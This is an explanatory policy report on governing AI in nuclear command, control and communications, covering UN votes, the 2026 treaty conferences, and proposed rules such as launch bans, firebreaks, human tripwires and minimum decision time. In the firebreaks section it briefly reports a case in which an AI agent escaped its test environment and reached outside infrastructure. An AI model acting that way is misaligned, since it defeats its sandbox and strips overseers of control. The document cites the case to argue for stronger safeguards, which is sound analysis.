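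In the seventh and eighth paragraphs, the Assembly takes note of existing promises. It attributes the "decision to use" wording to China and the United States, and the wider "informing and executing" wording to France and the United Kingdom, although the United States had also made the wider promise. The ninth paragraph covers the benefits of AI, chiefly for verifying disarmament, but not the possible benefits for early warning.

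Four operative paragraphs follow:

1. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI. This goes beyond most national pledges, because the object is the whole system and not only the decision to use a weapon.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which NC3 systems with AI stay under human control and never "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also wants these states to explain how they put the policies into practice, but only voluntarily and without harm to national security.
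3. It stresses an urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, meaning steps such as exchanges of information that reduce suspicion without limiting weapons. States are to develop these in existing forums. The Assembly did not choose a forum or set a deadline.
4. It places the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026.

It is unclear what, if anything, the agenda item has led to since. An agenda item lets states propose a second resolution but does not require them to.

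The term "nuclear-weapon State" in the second paragraph is ambiguous. The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines it as one of the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. If the Assembly used the term in that sense, it did not ask India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea to publish anything. The Assembly also left "artificial intelligence", "control" and "oversight" undefined.

Several states that voted for the text considered it too weak. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland complained that the text neither addresses what is specific about human control in the nuclear field nor sets out the follow-up work in enough detail. Switzerland abstained on the sixth paragraph of the preamble because, in its view, the paragraph mixed general digital risks with risks specific to AI and might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error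 could directly cause a nuclear incident. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of the original ambition in search of agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states had still refused to support the text.

### Why no nuclear-armed state voted for it

France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the General Assembly resolution. China, India and Pakistan abstained. The other votes against came from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026). Four of the governments that voted against had already promised human control or did so within months, and the Assembly quoted three of them approvingly in the preamble.

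Russia gave the fullest explanation. Its delegate said that discussing AI in nuclear systems separately from the rest of strategic stability was counterproductive, and that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in such a discussion. He also called the initiative premature, arguing that any commitment made before states agree on definitions would be speculative and open to conflicting interpretations.

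The three Western nuclear-weapon states objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3, according to an analysis by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. This is accurate, since the text's paragraph on benefits is about disarmament. But the objection may not fully explain why they voted against the text instead of abstaining. Japan and Australia were also concerned about balancing risks and opportunities, yet Japan abstained and Australia voted in favour. RSIS suggests that the nuclear-weapon states also wanted to keep even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct.

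The Assembly also adopted a second resolution that day, on military AI in general, which set up an informal exchange of views in Geneva. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions (*SIPRI Yearbook 2026*). The yearbook's chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, lists France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan among the co-sponsors. These three governments were willing to have the UN discuss military AI, but did not support the resolution on nuclear command.

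The United States and Russia voted against both texts. The United States had supported a similar general resolution in 2024. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that this time the American delegation objected to the general resolution, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". That objection would apply to almost any multilateral treaty on AI, but the United States could still accept a narrow agreement with one or two rivals.

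When India abstained, it stated clearly that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Its delegate added that AI might improve NC3, that states had not yet agreed on the concepts, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, sees little sign that India will automate its NC3 in the short to medium term, but argues that India should not commit to a rigid doctrine while China and Pakistan adopt new technology.

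Pakistan thought Mexico's text was too narrow because it left out nuclear risks from AI outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It also complained that the text ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states run their NC3 systems and how much they disclose about them. RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states.

None of these governments argued that a machine should be free to launch a nuclear weapon. They disagreed with the text on which systems it covers, who gets to discuss them, what the words mean and what a state would have to publish. A treaty on coupling would have to settle the same questions.

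### Two treaty conferences in 2026

The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty normally hold a conference every five years to review it. These conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, so a single state can block a document. The 2026 conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May (Reaching Critical Will, *NPT News in Review*, 2026), ended without consensus, like those of 2015 and 2022. Early in the conference, Reaching Critical Will, which campaigns for disarmament, described the debate as reflecting the tensions and conflicts outside the hall.

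The American and Russian pledges written for the conference remain in place despite this failure, because each is a national statement. But there is now no document agreed by all members that connects them. The United States has promised to keep a human in the loop for informing and executing a decision, and Russia has promised a decisive human role in the nuclear field. Neither has accepted the other's wording.

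The second conference, which closed on 4 December 2026, was the first review of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty bans the weapons outright for states that join it. Its 75 parties warned that AI and other new technologies in nuclear command, control, communication and early-warning systems could raise the risks, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting. Almost 150 countries took part, including signatories and observers.

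The parties named early warning in their declaration. False alarms begin in that part of the system, and the "decision to use" pledges leave it out. However, none of the parties owns a nuclear warning system. Their declaration may add to the political pressure on the states that do, but it cannot bind those states.

### What stands in the way of a negotiation

As of July 2026, the major nuclear powers had no talks under way on turning their pledges into rules, and AI is only part of the reason.

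During the Cold War and for decades afterwards, the United States negotiated with the Soviet Union, and then Russia, to limit two arsenals of roughly equal size. China's fast-growing stockpile now complicates that arrangement, though independent estimates put it at about 600 warheads in early 2025, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. In November 2025 the American delegate told the First Committee that disarmament was held up because China and Russia had not engaged in meaningful arms control, rather than by a lack of conferences or working groups.

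China holds that the states with the largest arsenals must cut first. In the same committee, it objected to a Japanese resolution that referred to "the three states with the largest nuclear arsenals", because it thought the phrase would help a certain superpower avoid its own responsibilities. In principle, this dispute need not prevent a deal on AI. A rule about automatic links would not involve counting warheads, so a smaller arsenal is no reason to stay out, and the Biden–Xi sentence shows that China can agree on such a point with a larger power. China's view of transparency is a harder problem. It told the committee that transparency should be voluntary and vary with each country's circumstances, but a limit on coupling would require states to reveal something to outsiders about how their command systems work.

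New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It also provided for inspections, regular notifications and a standing commission where officials could raise technical complaints, though much of this had stopped after Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Negotiators would still have found it easier to add AI to the agenda of a working commission than to create a new one.

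American plans for missile defence also make Russia and China reluctant to limit their own forces. President Trump ordered work on a national shield, now called Golden Dome, in January 2025, and the two countries criticised the project in a joint statement that May. Both worry that a shield could stop the few missiles they had left after an American first strike.

Missile defence also depends on tight coupling. An interceptor has minutes at most to reach its target, so the connections from sensors to interceptors must be fast and largely automatic. A treaty that limited such connections in general would limit missile defence, and the United States would probably demand an exemption. But missile defence shares satellites with nuclear early warning, so that exemption could also cover much of the warning system.

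In comments to the UN, Russia opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the term has no clear definition in international law. It rejected "context-appropriate human control and judgement", "predictability", "reliability", "traceability" and "explainability" for the same reason. These are most of the terms that other governments and researchers use to describe what they want from military AI.

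The objection has some force, because two states can sign a treaty with an undefined term and do different things. For more than a decade, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have been discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which pick out and attack targets without human intervention once someone activates them. Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 the parties were still arguing over whether the word "lethal" belonged in the description, and whether a system had to "identify" targets as well as select and engage them. Most states supported "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but disagreed on whether international humanitarian law already requires it. India and Israel questioned whether such control and judgment would apply during design and deployment as well as use.

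The talks also show that states can make progress on definitions by negotiating. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). If states had to settle every definition first, as Russia's position implies, they might never start negotiating. Russia also applies the standard unevenly, since its own nuclear pledge relies on the terms "decisive role" and "strict oversight", which it has not defined.

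Besides raising objections about definitions, Russia opposed any binding measure at the informal exchange on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). The United States did not attend. Participants spent most of the three days on conventional operations, although many insisted that humans must make nuclear decisions. They reached no consensus on rules and largely agreed to keep talking.

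### Where could states negotiate?

The possible forums differ in who belongs to them, how they decide and what they may discuss.

| Forum | Nuclear-armed states taking part | How it decides | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All nine | Majority vote | Cannot bind them |
| Conference on Disarmament, Geneva | All nine | Consensus | Long deadlocked |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty reviews | The five recognised nuclear powers | Consensus | Leaves out the other four |
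| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | All except North Korea | Consensus | Concerns conventional weapons |
| Prohibition treaty meetings | None | Agreement among the parties | No owner of the systems takes part |
| REAIM summits | Those that choose to come | Voluntary endorsement | Produces no obligations |
| Direct talks | Two or more, by agreement | Agreement of each | Shuts out everyone else |

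The General Assembly is the easiest place to pass a text, because no state has a veto. But it is poorly suited to binding nuclear-armed states, which can lose a vote by a wide margin without changing their policies. It can still keep the subject on its agenda and press governments to publish their policies. The UN Security Council can impose obligations, but its five permanent members are the same five nuclear powers, and each has a veto. Bruun and colleagues count three formal Council meetings on AI between 2023 and 2025. South Korea convened the latest, which was not meant to produce a decision.

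In principle, the Conference on Disarmament is the obvious place to negotiate a treaty on AI and nuclear weapons, since it exists to negotiate treaties and all nine nuclear-armed states belong to it. But it has not completed a treaty since the 1990s. India favours it for nuclear negotiations, while Mexico regretted in the First Committee that the conference still could not begin negotiations.

Bruun and colleagues point out that if a consensus forum fails to agree on rules for autonomous weapons, governments could negotiate a treaty outside the UN, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They may need to, because the convention's review conference in November 2026 ended without resolving the mandate for further talks, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). This approach would not work for nuclear command. Many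 countries owned landmines and could give up their own, but only nine governments have nuclear command systems, and a treaty without those governments would not limit any of these systems.

The remaining option is direct talks among some of the nine nuclear-armed states. Russia said it preferred this format when it voted against Mexico's text. Small groups can discuss secret systems more freely than an assembly of 193 states, and need not satisfy governments that want to use the talks to advance general disarmament. The serious drawback is that countries that would suffer in a nuclear war would have no say in the rules and might not learn what they were.

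A first agreement between two of the large powers would be easier to reach than one among all nine nuclear-armed states, but it would do less to protect against a false alarm in South Asia or on the Korean peninsula. The Biden–Xi sentence did not require either government to define AI or describe its command system. A limit on coupling would require the parties at least to agree on which connections it covers, and so far the nuclear-armed states have declined to begin that work together.

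## What rules have been proposed?

Nobody appears to have published a full draft treaty on AI in nuclear command. Most proposals come from researchers, campaigners and Nobel laureates, not governments, and most are no longer than a paragraph.

The best-known proposal is the Rome Declaration of July 2026. According to Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, more than 200 people met for three days outside Rome, including Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists, religious leaders and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The declaration they adopted, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), calls for a treaty to ban the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that command and launch nuclear weapons. It doesn't explain what makes integration reckless, so a government could sign such a treaty and maintain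 that all its own projects are careful. The declaration also makes narrower requests that would be easier to turn into treaty rules.

The possible rules fall into six types, which differ in the links between systems they would cut. They include one idea that nobody seems to have proposed as a treaty rule.

| Rule | What it would cut | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| No automated launch decision | Model output that triggers a launch | Everything that informs the decision |
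| No AI in named NC3 functions | All AI links within those functions | AI in the systems that feed them |
| Firebreaks | Automatic commands across the barrier | Errors that a person carries across it |
| One warning channel without AI | A model shared by every channel | Other shared faults, and AI used after the warning |
| Minimum decision time | No link, but it adds slack to the whole chain | Bad information |
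| No interference with another state's NC3 | Attacks that reach the system from outside | Errors that start inside it |

### Banning automated launch

The simplest proposed rule forbids giving software the ability to order a nuclear launch by itself. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly wants this rule to apply to the "final decision" to launch. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an easily achievable early goal. They believe no such system is in operation yet, though Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, an autonomous nuclear-armed underwater vehicle.

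Su and colleagues add that the ban might have to cover every platform able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Otherwise a state could avoid it by calling a system conventional. Broadening the ban would make it much more burdensome, because several air forces have aircraft that can carry both kinds of weapon and would have to give up autonomy in those aircraft even for conventional missions.

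A proposal in Lawfare goes further and would ban research and development on both semiautonomous and fully autonomous nuclear weapons. Read broadly, "semiautonomous" covers any missile that steers itself to a target a person has chosen, including most nuclear missiles in service. No nuclear-armed state would accept a ban that broad, so the term would need a narrow definition.

A basic ban on delegating nuclear launches to machines would require states to give up very little. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate a launch this way, now or later. If so, a ban would mostly prohibit something states do not want to do. They would lose the ability to guarantee retaliation even if an enemy kills their leaders, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* rates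 automated retaliation as highly risky and advises against it.

A ban that requires governments to give up little now could still be worth having, because they may change their minds. Su and colleagues report that in December 2024 the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces called replacing a human in the decision "currently impractical", saying his service had not yet fully studied the technology. That objection could disappear as AI improves, but a binding ban would remain in force. However, a commentary in War on the Rocks points out that keeping AI from taking control of the weapons does little about the real risks of unintended launch.

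### Limiting AI in named functions

Negotiators could list the functions of NC3, such as early warning, target selection and advice on how to respond, and decide for each one whether to forbid AI, allow it or allow it under conditions. This would give "reckless integration" a definite meaning.

Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he proposes banning the use of AI-assisted software to select targets for nuclear war plans or for "adaptive nuclear targeting", the choice of new targets once a nuclear conflict has begun. The ban would slow targeting. For example, if an enemy moved its mobile missiles during a war, human planners would need longer to revise the options they give the leader.

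In the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024), Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang call it premature to rely on AI even for recognising patterns in early-warning data. Developers would have to rely largely on simulations for training, and a model trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks might learn warning signs that mean little in practice. It could then mistake a conventional strike, or a single nuclear explosion meant as a demonstration, for the start of an all-out attack.

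Other analysts think AI could help most in early warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* argues that using it there could give leaders more time. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, thinks it could help prevent escalation if states understand the risks better. A complete ban on AI in early warning would give up these benefits. Extending the ban to maintenance would also rule out one of the safer uses of AI while barely improving safety.

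Saltini, writing for the European Leadership Network in 2025, proposes a threshold rather than a list of specific uses. An AI system passes if none of its failures could lead to a miscalculation or raise the risk of catastrophe. An opaque image-recognition model that feeds an early-warning system with no backup would fail. The same model might pass if engineers had largely dealt with its hallucinations and security flaws, and a separate system could do the job without it. Saltini suggests that further research could let the nuclear-weapon states agree on such thresholds.

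This test is a more sensible way to judge risk than a list of functions, because it accounts for what surrounds the model. But it would be harder to turn into a treaty. Each government would have to apply it to its own secret systems, and two honest governments could reach different answers about similar equipment. They might also be unable to apply it at all. Shanahan points out that no existing model or simulation can reproduce the whole of nuclear command in a real crisis, so nobody can fully test whether a failure would spread.

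Neither approach covers AI outside NC3, such as a language model that an intelligence agency uses to write summaries for warning officers. If the list were extended to everything that might inform a nuclear decision, it would include much of a modern military.

### Firebreaks

The Arms Control Association has done the most to promote firebreaks. In 2024 Klare and Liang recommended separating early-warning systems from the systems that authorise nuclear use, and requiring a person to transfer the output of one to the other. An officer might read a warning on one machine and enter it by hand on another, with no cable between them.

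Kimball repeated the idea in July 2026, asking for AI in early warning to be physically disconnected from launch authority. He also called for automated "tripwires" in advanced command systems to block any step toward nuclear use that no human has approved. Two months later, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) called for technical talks among the nuclear-armed states on such firebreaks. He wanted these states to commit first to human control over nuclear use, ideally in a binding agreement.

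No software fault can carry a command across a physical gap, because the systems are not connected. An automated tripwire can guard systems that must exchange data all the time, but it is itself software, so it can contain errors and an intruder can try to disable it. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a commentary by Nikita Gryazin, favours several layers of barriers that keep an AI tool away from data and functions outside its authorised role. Gryazin cites a recent case in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and reached outside infrastructure. He takes this as evidence that assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, though he accepts that it does not show that a language model could break into nuclear command.

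An officer at the barrier who trusts the warning system will copy a false alarm from one machine to the other, just as a direct connection would. The delay helps only if the officer can consult another source and is allowed to refuse to copy the alarm.

These barriers all sit inside the nuclear system, between warning and launch. Negotiators could also add a firebreak between nuclear and conventional networks. Kimball warns that if the two are connected, a wrong setting in software written mainly for conventional operations could cause accidental nuclear use. A firebreak would guard against that error but not against entanglement.

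Complete separation would be very expensive. Klare and Liang concede that the nuclear and conventional sides are "inevitably entangled", because nuclear missions need conventional support, such as tanker aircraft to refuel a bomber. They also quote a former senior US Air Force officer who wanted "seamless integration" of both. A more realistic rule would let information cross between the networks but require a person to approve any command that crosses. This would somewhat slow coordination between the two forces, which American planners hope to speed up by connecting them.

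Advocates of firebreaks admit their ideas are at an early stage. *Firebreaks*, a project description from the European Leadership Network, calls existing recommendations "tentative and scattershot". In this joint project, the network, the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab plan to write a menu of specific policies and test them in tabletop exercises, first for the United States and then for other nuclear-armed states.

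### Keeping one warning channel free of AI

An old safeguard called dual phenomenology requires checking a warning against two different kinds of sensor. A treaty rule that follows from this safeguard would let a state use AI to interpret one kind of sensor but not the other, though no government or research group appears to have proposed it.

The dual check may already be weakening. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* says China's military is trying to react faster and to merge data from several types of sensor. The foundation thinks this compromises the dual check and makes false positives more likely. Saltini recommends running other systems alongside AI so that the whole keeps working if the AI fails, and an AI-free channel would be a strict version of that advice.

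The earlier example of two warning channels shows roughly what the rule could achieve. In that example, AI cut each channel's false alarms from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000, but the channels shared 10% of their errors, so both were wrong together about once in 50,000 cases. If only one channel uses AI and the two share no errors, both will be wrong together once in 5 million cases, or 100 times less often. Using two AI models that share no errors would lower the rate further, to once in 25 million. But it is hard to be sure that two models are unrelated, since their developers may have used the same training data or underlying software, and easier to be sure that a channel doesn't use a model at all.

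Keeping AI out of one channel could mean more missed attacks. Suppose AI also cuts each channel's misses from one in 100 to one in 500, and a state believes a warning only when both channels agree. The state would fail to confirm about one attack in 250 with AI in both channels, and about one in 80 with AI in only one. A government would also need to decide in advance what to do when the channels disagree. If its officers always sided with the AI, the other channel would not protect against the AI's mistakes.

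### A minimum time for human decision

A treaty could require states to arrange their forces so that leaders always have a minimum amount of time to decide. This would restore the slack that tight coupling removes while leaving every link in place, and it would guard against errors from any source, including people. Negotiators could also write such a rule without defining AI, which is a practical advantage.

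The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly asks states to extend decision time, lower alert levels and move away from launch on warning, in the part of its declaration on nuclear disarmament, which is separate from the proposed treaty on AI. Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to give up plans for prompt retaliation. Gryazin, writing for the European Leadership Network, recommends de-alerting, which means keeping weapons in a state that makes them slower to launch. He adds that decision-makers must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions, and have the time and authority to disregard it.

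None of these three texts specifies a number of minutes, and the rule's effect would depend on that number. A guaranteed ten minutes for the leader might fit within the half-hour flight of a long-range missile and would mainly force commanders to speed up or simplify the earlier steps, which could encourage them to use more AI there. A guaranteed hour would make launch on warning impossible, since the missiles would land before the hour was up.

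That longer minimum would be much riskier for a state with vulnerable silos than for one with submarines that can survive a first strike. AI may also be making the minimum harder to accept. Su and colleagues warn that AI could make states fear for the survival of their nuclear forces, which could push them toward launch on warning. The states with the most reason to want more time could therefore be the least willing to promise it.

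### Leaving each other's command systems alone

The most detailed recent proposals on cyber operations come from Melanie Sisson, an American scholar at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tianjiao Jiang, a Chinese scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai. Brookings published them in September 2026 as *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both scholars take part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report (Baptista and Chen, 2026), describes their recommendations.

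Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell whether the rival government had ordered the attack. Jiang proposes explicit red lines against AI that autonomously decides to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems. He would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for AI incidents. He also wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" jointly, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

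Sisson's rule would still let a general order an attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and have AI carry it out. Jiang's red line seems to allow this too. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly wants states to prevent all cyber operations against NC3, whether a human or an AI starts them. This broader rule would better reduce the danger of escalation, because a leader whose warning screens go blank has reason to fear a nuclear strike even if a human ordered the intrusion. States may find the narrower rule easier to accept, since it lets each side keep the option of attacking NC3.

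A state that can disrupt an enemy's command system might hope to prevent some missiles from being launched, or to limit the damage in a nuclear war. A ban on disrupting these systems would take away that option. States would give up even more if an enemy's nuclear and conventional forces were entangled by sharing a communications network, because the ban would put the whole network off limits, even during a conventional war. A state could then protect its conventional communications by routing nuclear orders through them. The ban would therefore give states a reason to mix the two, which other proposals try to discourage.

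A rule about cyber operations would also not cover physical attacks. Su and colleagues report that AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so a treaty among the nuclear-armed states would not have bound it. Kimball writes that India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 war.

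Sisson and Jiang's proposals have some standing because the dialogue helps to inform official discussions, but Baptista and Chen found that neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a paper on the website of the Tsinghua centre that co-hosts the dialogue, Xiao also favours red lines that both countries recognise. Xiao suggests starting more modestly, with Sisson's earlier proposal to rank risks.

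### Rules outside the nuclear field

Proposals on autonomous conventional weapons are further along. Klare and Liang want binding rules requiring constant human oversight of these weapons and automatic shutdown of any weapon that loses radio contact with its controllers. They argue that this would reduce the risk of a faulty weapon mistakenly attacking an enemy's nuclear command or retaliatory forces. The Arms Control Association has submitted similar proposals to the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons and to the Secretary-General.

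The shutdown rule would make autonomous weapons less useful in a war with heavy jamming. Armed forces want autonomy partly so that a drone can finish its mission after the enemy has cut its radio link, but under this rule the enemy could disable the drone by jamming it. The rule also depends on a permanent connection between the weapon and its controllers, so it limits what the weapon may do alone but not how closely it may be tied to a command network. Nobody seems to have worked out a rule on how close that tie may be.

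According to Lawfare, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons had produced 11 guiding principles but no treaty after a decade of meetings. States have since agreed on a text that defines these weapons, but the future of the talks remains unsettled. In 2024, Pakistan went further than most states by submitting a paper that suggested elements of a legal instrument.

Su and colleagues doubt that states will accept blanket bans on military capabilities, because states want the advantages too much. They instead suggest rules of behaviour modelled on the American–Soviet agreements of 1972 on incidents at sea and 1989 on dangerous military activities. States could agree, for example, on how AI-enabled underwater drones should behave near another country's missile submarines. They would give up some freedom to track those submarines closely. A voluntary code for unplanned naval encounters, which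 China, France, Russia and the United States joined in 2014, could be a starting point. The proposal is still an outline, without specific distances, signals or procedures for AI systems.

### Treaty, protocol or bilateral agreement?

A stand-alone treaty would be the most complete solution, because it could set its own definitions, include inspections and be open to all nine nuclear-armed states. It is also the least likely to happen soon. The South China Morning Post reports that the head of the UN's disarmament research institute considers a global convention on military AI unrealistic in the current climate. A treaty limited to nuclear command would need far fewer parties, but they include the governments least willing to negotiate. Gryazin, writing for the European Leadership Network, argues that the treaty proposed in Rome deserves serious consideration, and that states should build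 confidence through smaller steps while they negotiate.

The Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025) describes the Normandy P5 Initiative, in which specialists from the five recognised nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) discussed nuclear risks from 2022 to 2024. Such a dialogue can produce ideas that governments later adopt, but it does not commit them to anything. A related brief, the institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain*, argues for an international framework on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

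A protocol would add new rules to an existing treaty and use that treaty's membership and procedures. The obvious treaty for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members have added protocols before. No existing treaty is a good candidate for nuclear command, because of the gaps in membership and subject matter already described.

A bilateral agreement would need the fewest signatures, and the United States and China have recently moved a little closer to one. When President Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to the American summary, the next exchange is due by November. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, stresses that these plans are not arms control, because they would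 not restrain either country's AI and include no verification or enforcement. Kimball had urged the two presidents to use the summit to begin talks on rules for AI in nuclear systems. The only related statement in the passages Lonergan quotes from the official summaries is a general one, in the Chinese summary, that AI must remain under human control.

The form of an agreement depends partly on the rule. A ban on automated launch could be a one-sentence joint statement. A promise not to interfere with nuclear command suits a deal between two rivals, since each gains directly from the other's restraint. A minimum decision time is poorly suited to a bilateral deal because the United States could not relax its alert posture for China's sake while it still feared a sudden Russian attack. Limits on named functions would require a longer text, with an agreed list of the functions and a definition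 of each.

Negotiators would find few models for the text of such a treaty. Su and colleagues note that members of the US Congress introduced a bill in 2023 to prohibit using federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. The bill is written in legal language, but it covers only the launch and applies only to the United States.

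## How could a treaty define a forbidden connection?

Negotiators who wanted to ban some connections between AI and nuclear command would have to define three things: what counts as AI, which military systems the ban covers, and how close a connection is too close. Governments have not agreed on any of them. A mistake in one definition can make the other two ineffective. For example, a precise definition of AI would achieve little if the treaty left out the satellites that warn of an attack.

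### What counts as AI?

One approach is to name the forbidden AI technique. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) defines AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as systems trained on large datasets, rather than systems that follow pre-programmed rules. A ban using this definition would still allow the rule-based programs that states have used since the Cold War. An article from the European Leadership Network names a narrower technique, calling for a moratorium on putting neural networks, the basis of deep learning, into critical NC3 systems until engineers can fully explain how the networks work.

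If the definition excluded pre-programmed systems, engineers could get around it by training a neural network and then using it to generate a long list of fixed rules that gives nearly the same answers. Because the list is pre-programmed, a government could claim that the treaty does not apply. The treaty would also allow a hand-written program that launched missiles whenever three sensors reported an explosion, even though this would be among the tightest possible connections.

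A definition by function avoids this problem because it depends on what the software does rather than how it works. For example, negotiators might ban software that judges whether an object is a missile. The international ban on blinding laser weapons, quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is a precedent. It covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if that is only one of their combat functions.

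The phrase "specifically designed" would work badly for AI. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that general-purpose models make it easy to turn a civilian system to military use, such as when a customer-support model is repurposed for intelligence analysis, which it was not designed to do. A treaty would therefore have to cover what the software is used for, whatever its designers intended. Even then, a state could move the forbidden function to a neighbouring office that the treaty does not mention and have that office send back the result.

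A treaty could define a forbidden connection by its effect, without needing to mention AI. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, borrow this idea from nuclear power regulation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission illustrates it with a skydiver's parachute. The regulator requires the parachute to open above 5,000 feet but lets the designer choose between a ripcord and an automatic device. Similarly, Saltini and Pan suggest that states could agree to keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below, for example, one in 10 million per year, using any mix of AI and other systems.

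To show compliance, a state would multiply the AI's yearly error rate by the probability that each safeguard fails. Suppose that once every ten years an AI reports a missile that does not exist. A backup system fails to correct one such error in 100, officers miss one in 100 of the rest, and a leader would order a launch in one of every 1,000 cases that remain. The risk of a launch is then one in 100 million per year, well within the limit. But if officers under stress trust the machine and miss one error in five, the risk rises to one in 5 million, twice the limit.

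A government that wanted to keep its system could choose the more favourable figure, perhaps sincerely. Nobody could prove it wrong from experience, because the nuclear age has lasted only about 80 years. Multiplying the figures also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which would be untrue if they shared data or a model. Saltini and Pan accept that such calculations handle human and organisational failings poorly, and that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees by itself.

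### Which systems are covered?

"NC3" has no single agreed meaning. Su and colleagues report that in China the term refers mainly to the software used in technical command systems, while the American definition covers the infrastructure for awareness, planning, decision-making and directing forces. If the two countries signed a treaty on "AI in NC3" without agreeing on a definition, each could apply its own and the treaty would restrict different systems in each country.

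A list of functions would be clearer, but some functions are very broad. American doctrine, as Shanahan summarises it, divides nuclear command into force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. Force management includes maintenance, and situation monitoring includes collecting information on "worldwide events of interest", which could cover a program that summarises newspapers. Banning AI from all five functions would therefore prohibit a lot of harmless software.

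The treaty that the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly called for in Rome has the opposite problem. It would cover nuclear "command, control, and launch systems", which leaves out communications and early warning. A government could argue that its warning satellites, where false alarms begin, are not command systems and so are not covered.

### Four wordings and five connections

Few of these difficulties are visible until someone applies the words to particular equipment. Five hypothetical connections make a reasonable test:

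- **Satellite filter.** A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, examines infrared data from warning satellites and discards whatever it judges harmless. Officers see only what is left.
- **Briefing model.** During a crisis, a language model reads incoming reports and gives the leader a single list of conventional and nuclear responses.
- **Sensor switcher.** A battle-management program is running a conventional air war. It can turn a radar that also watches for nuclear missiles toward another part of the sky, and it does not ask anyone first.
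- **Maintenance scheduler.** A program predicts which missile parts will fail and proposes dates for technicians to replace them.
- **Missile defence.** A model identifies an incoming missile, and a battery fires a conventional interceptor at it. A supervisor can stop the launch but does not have to approve it.

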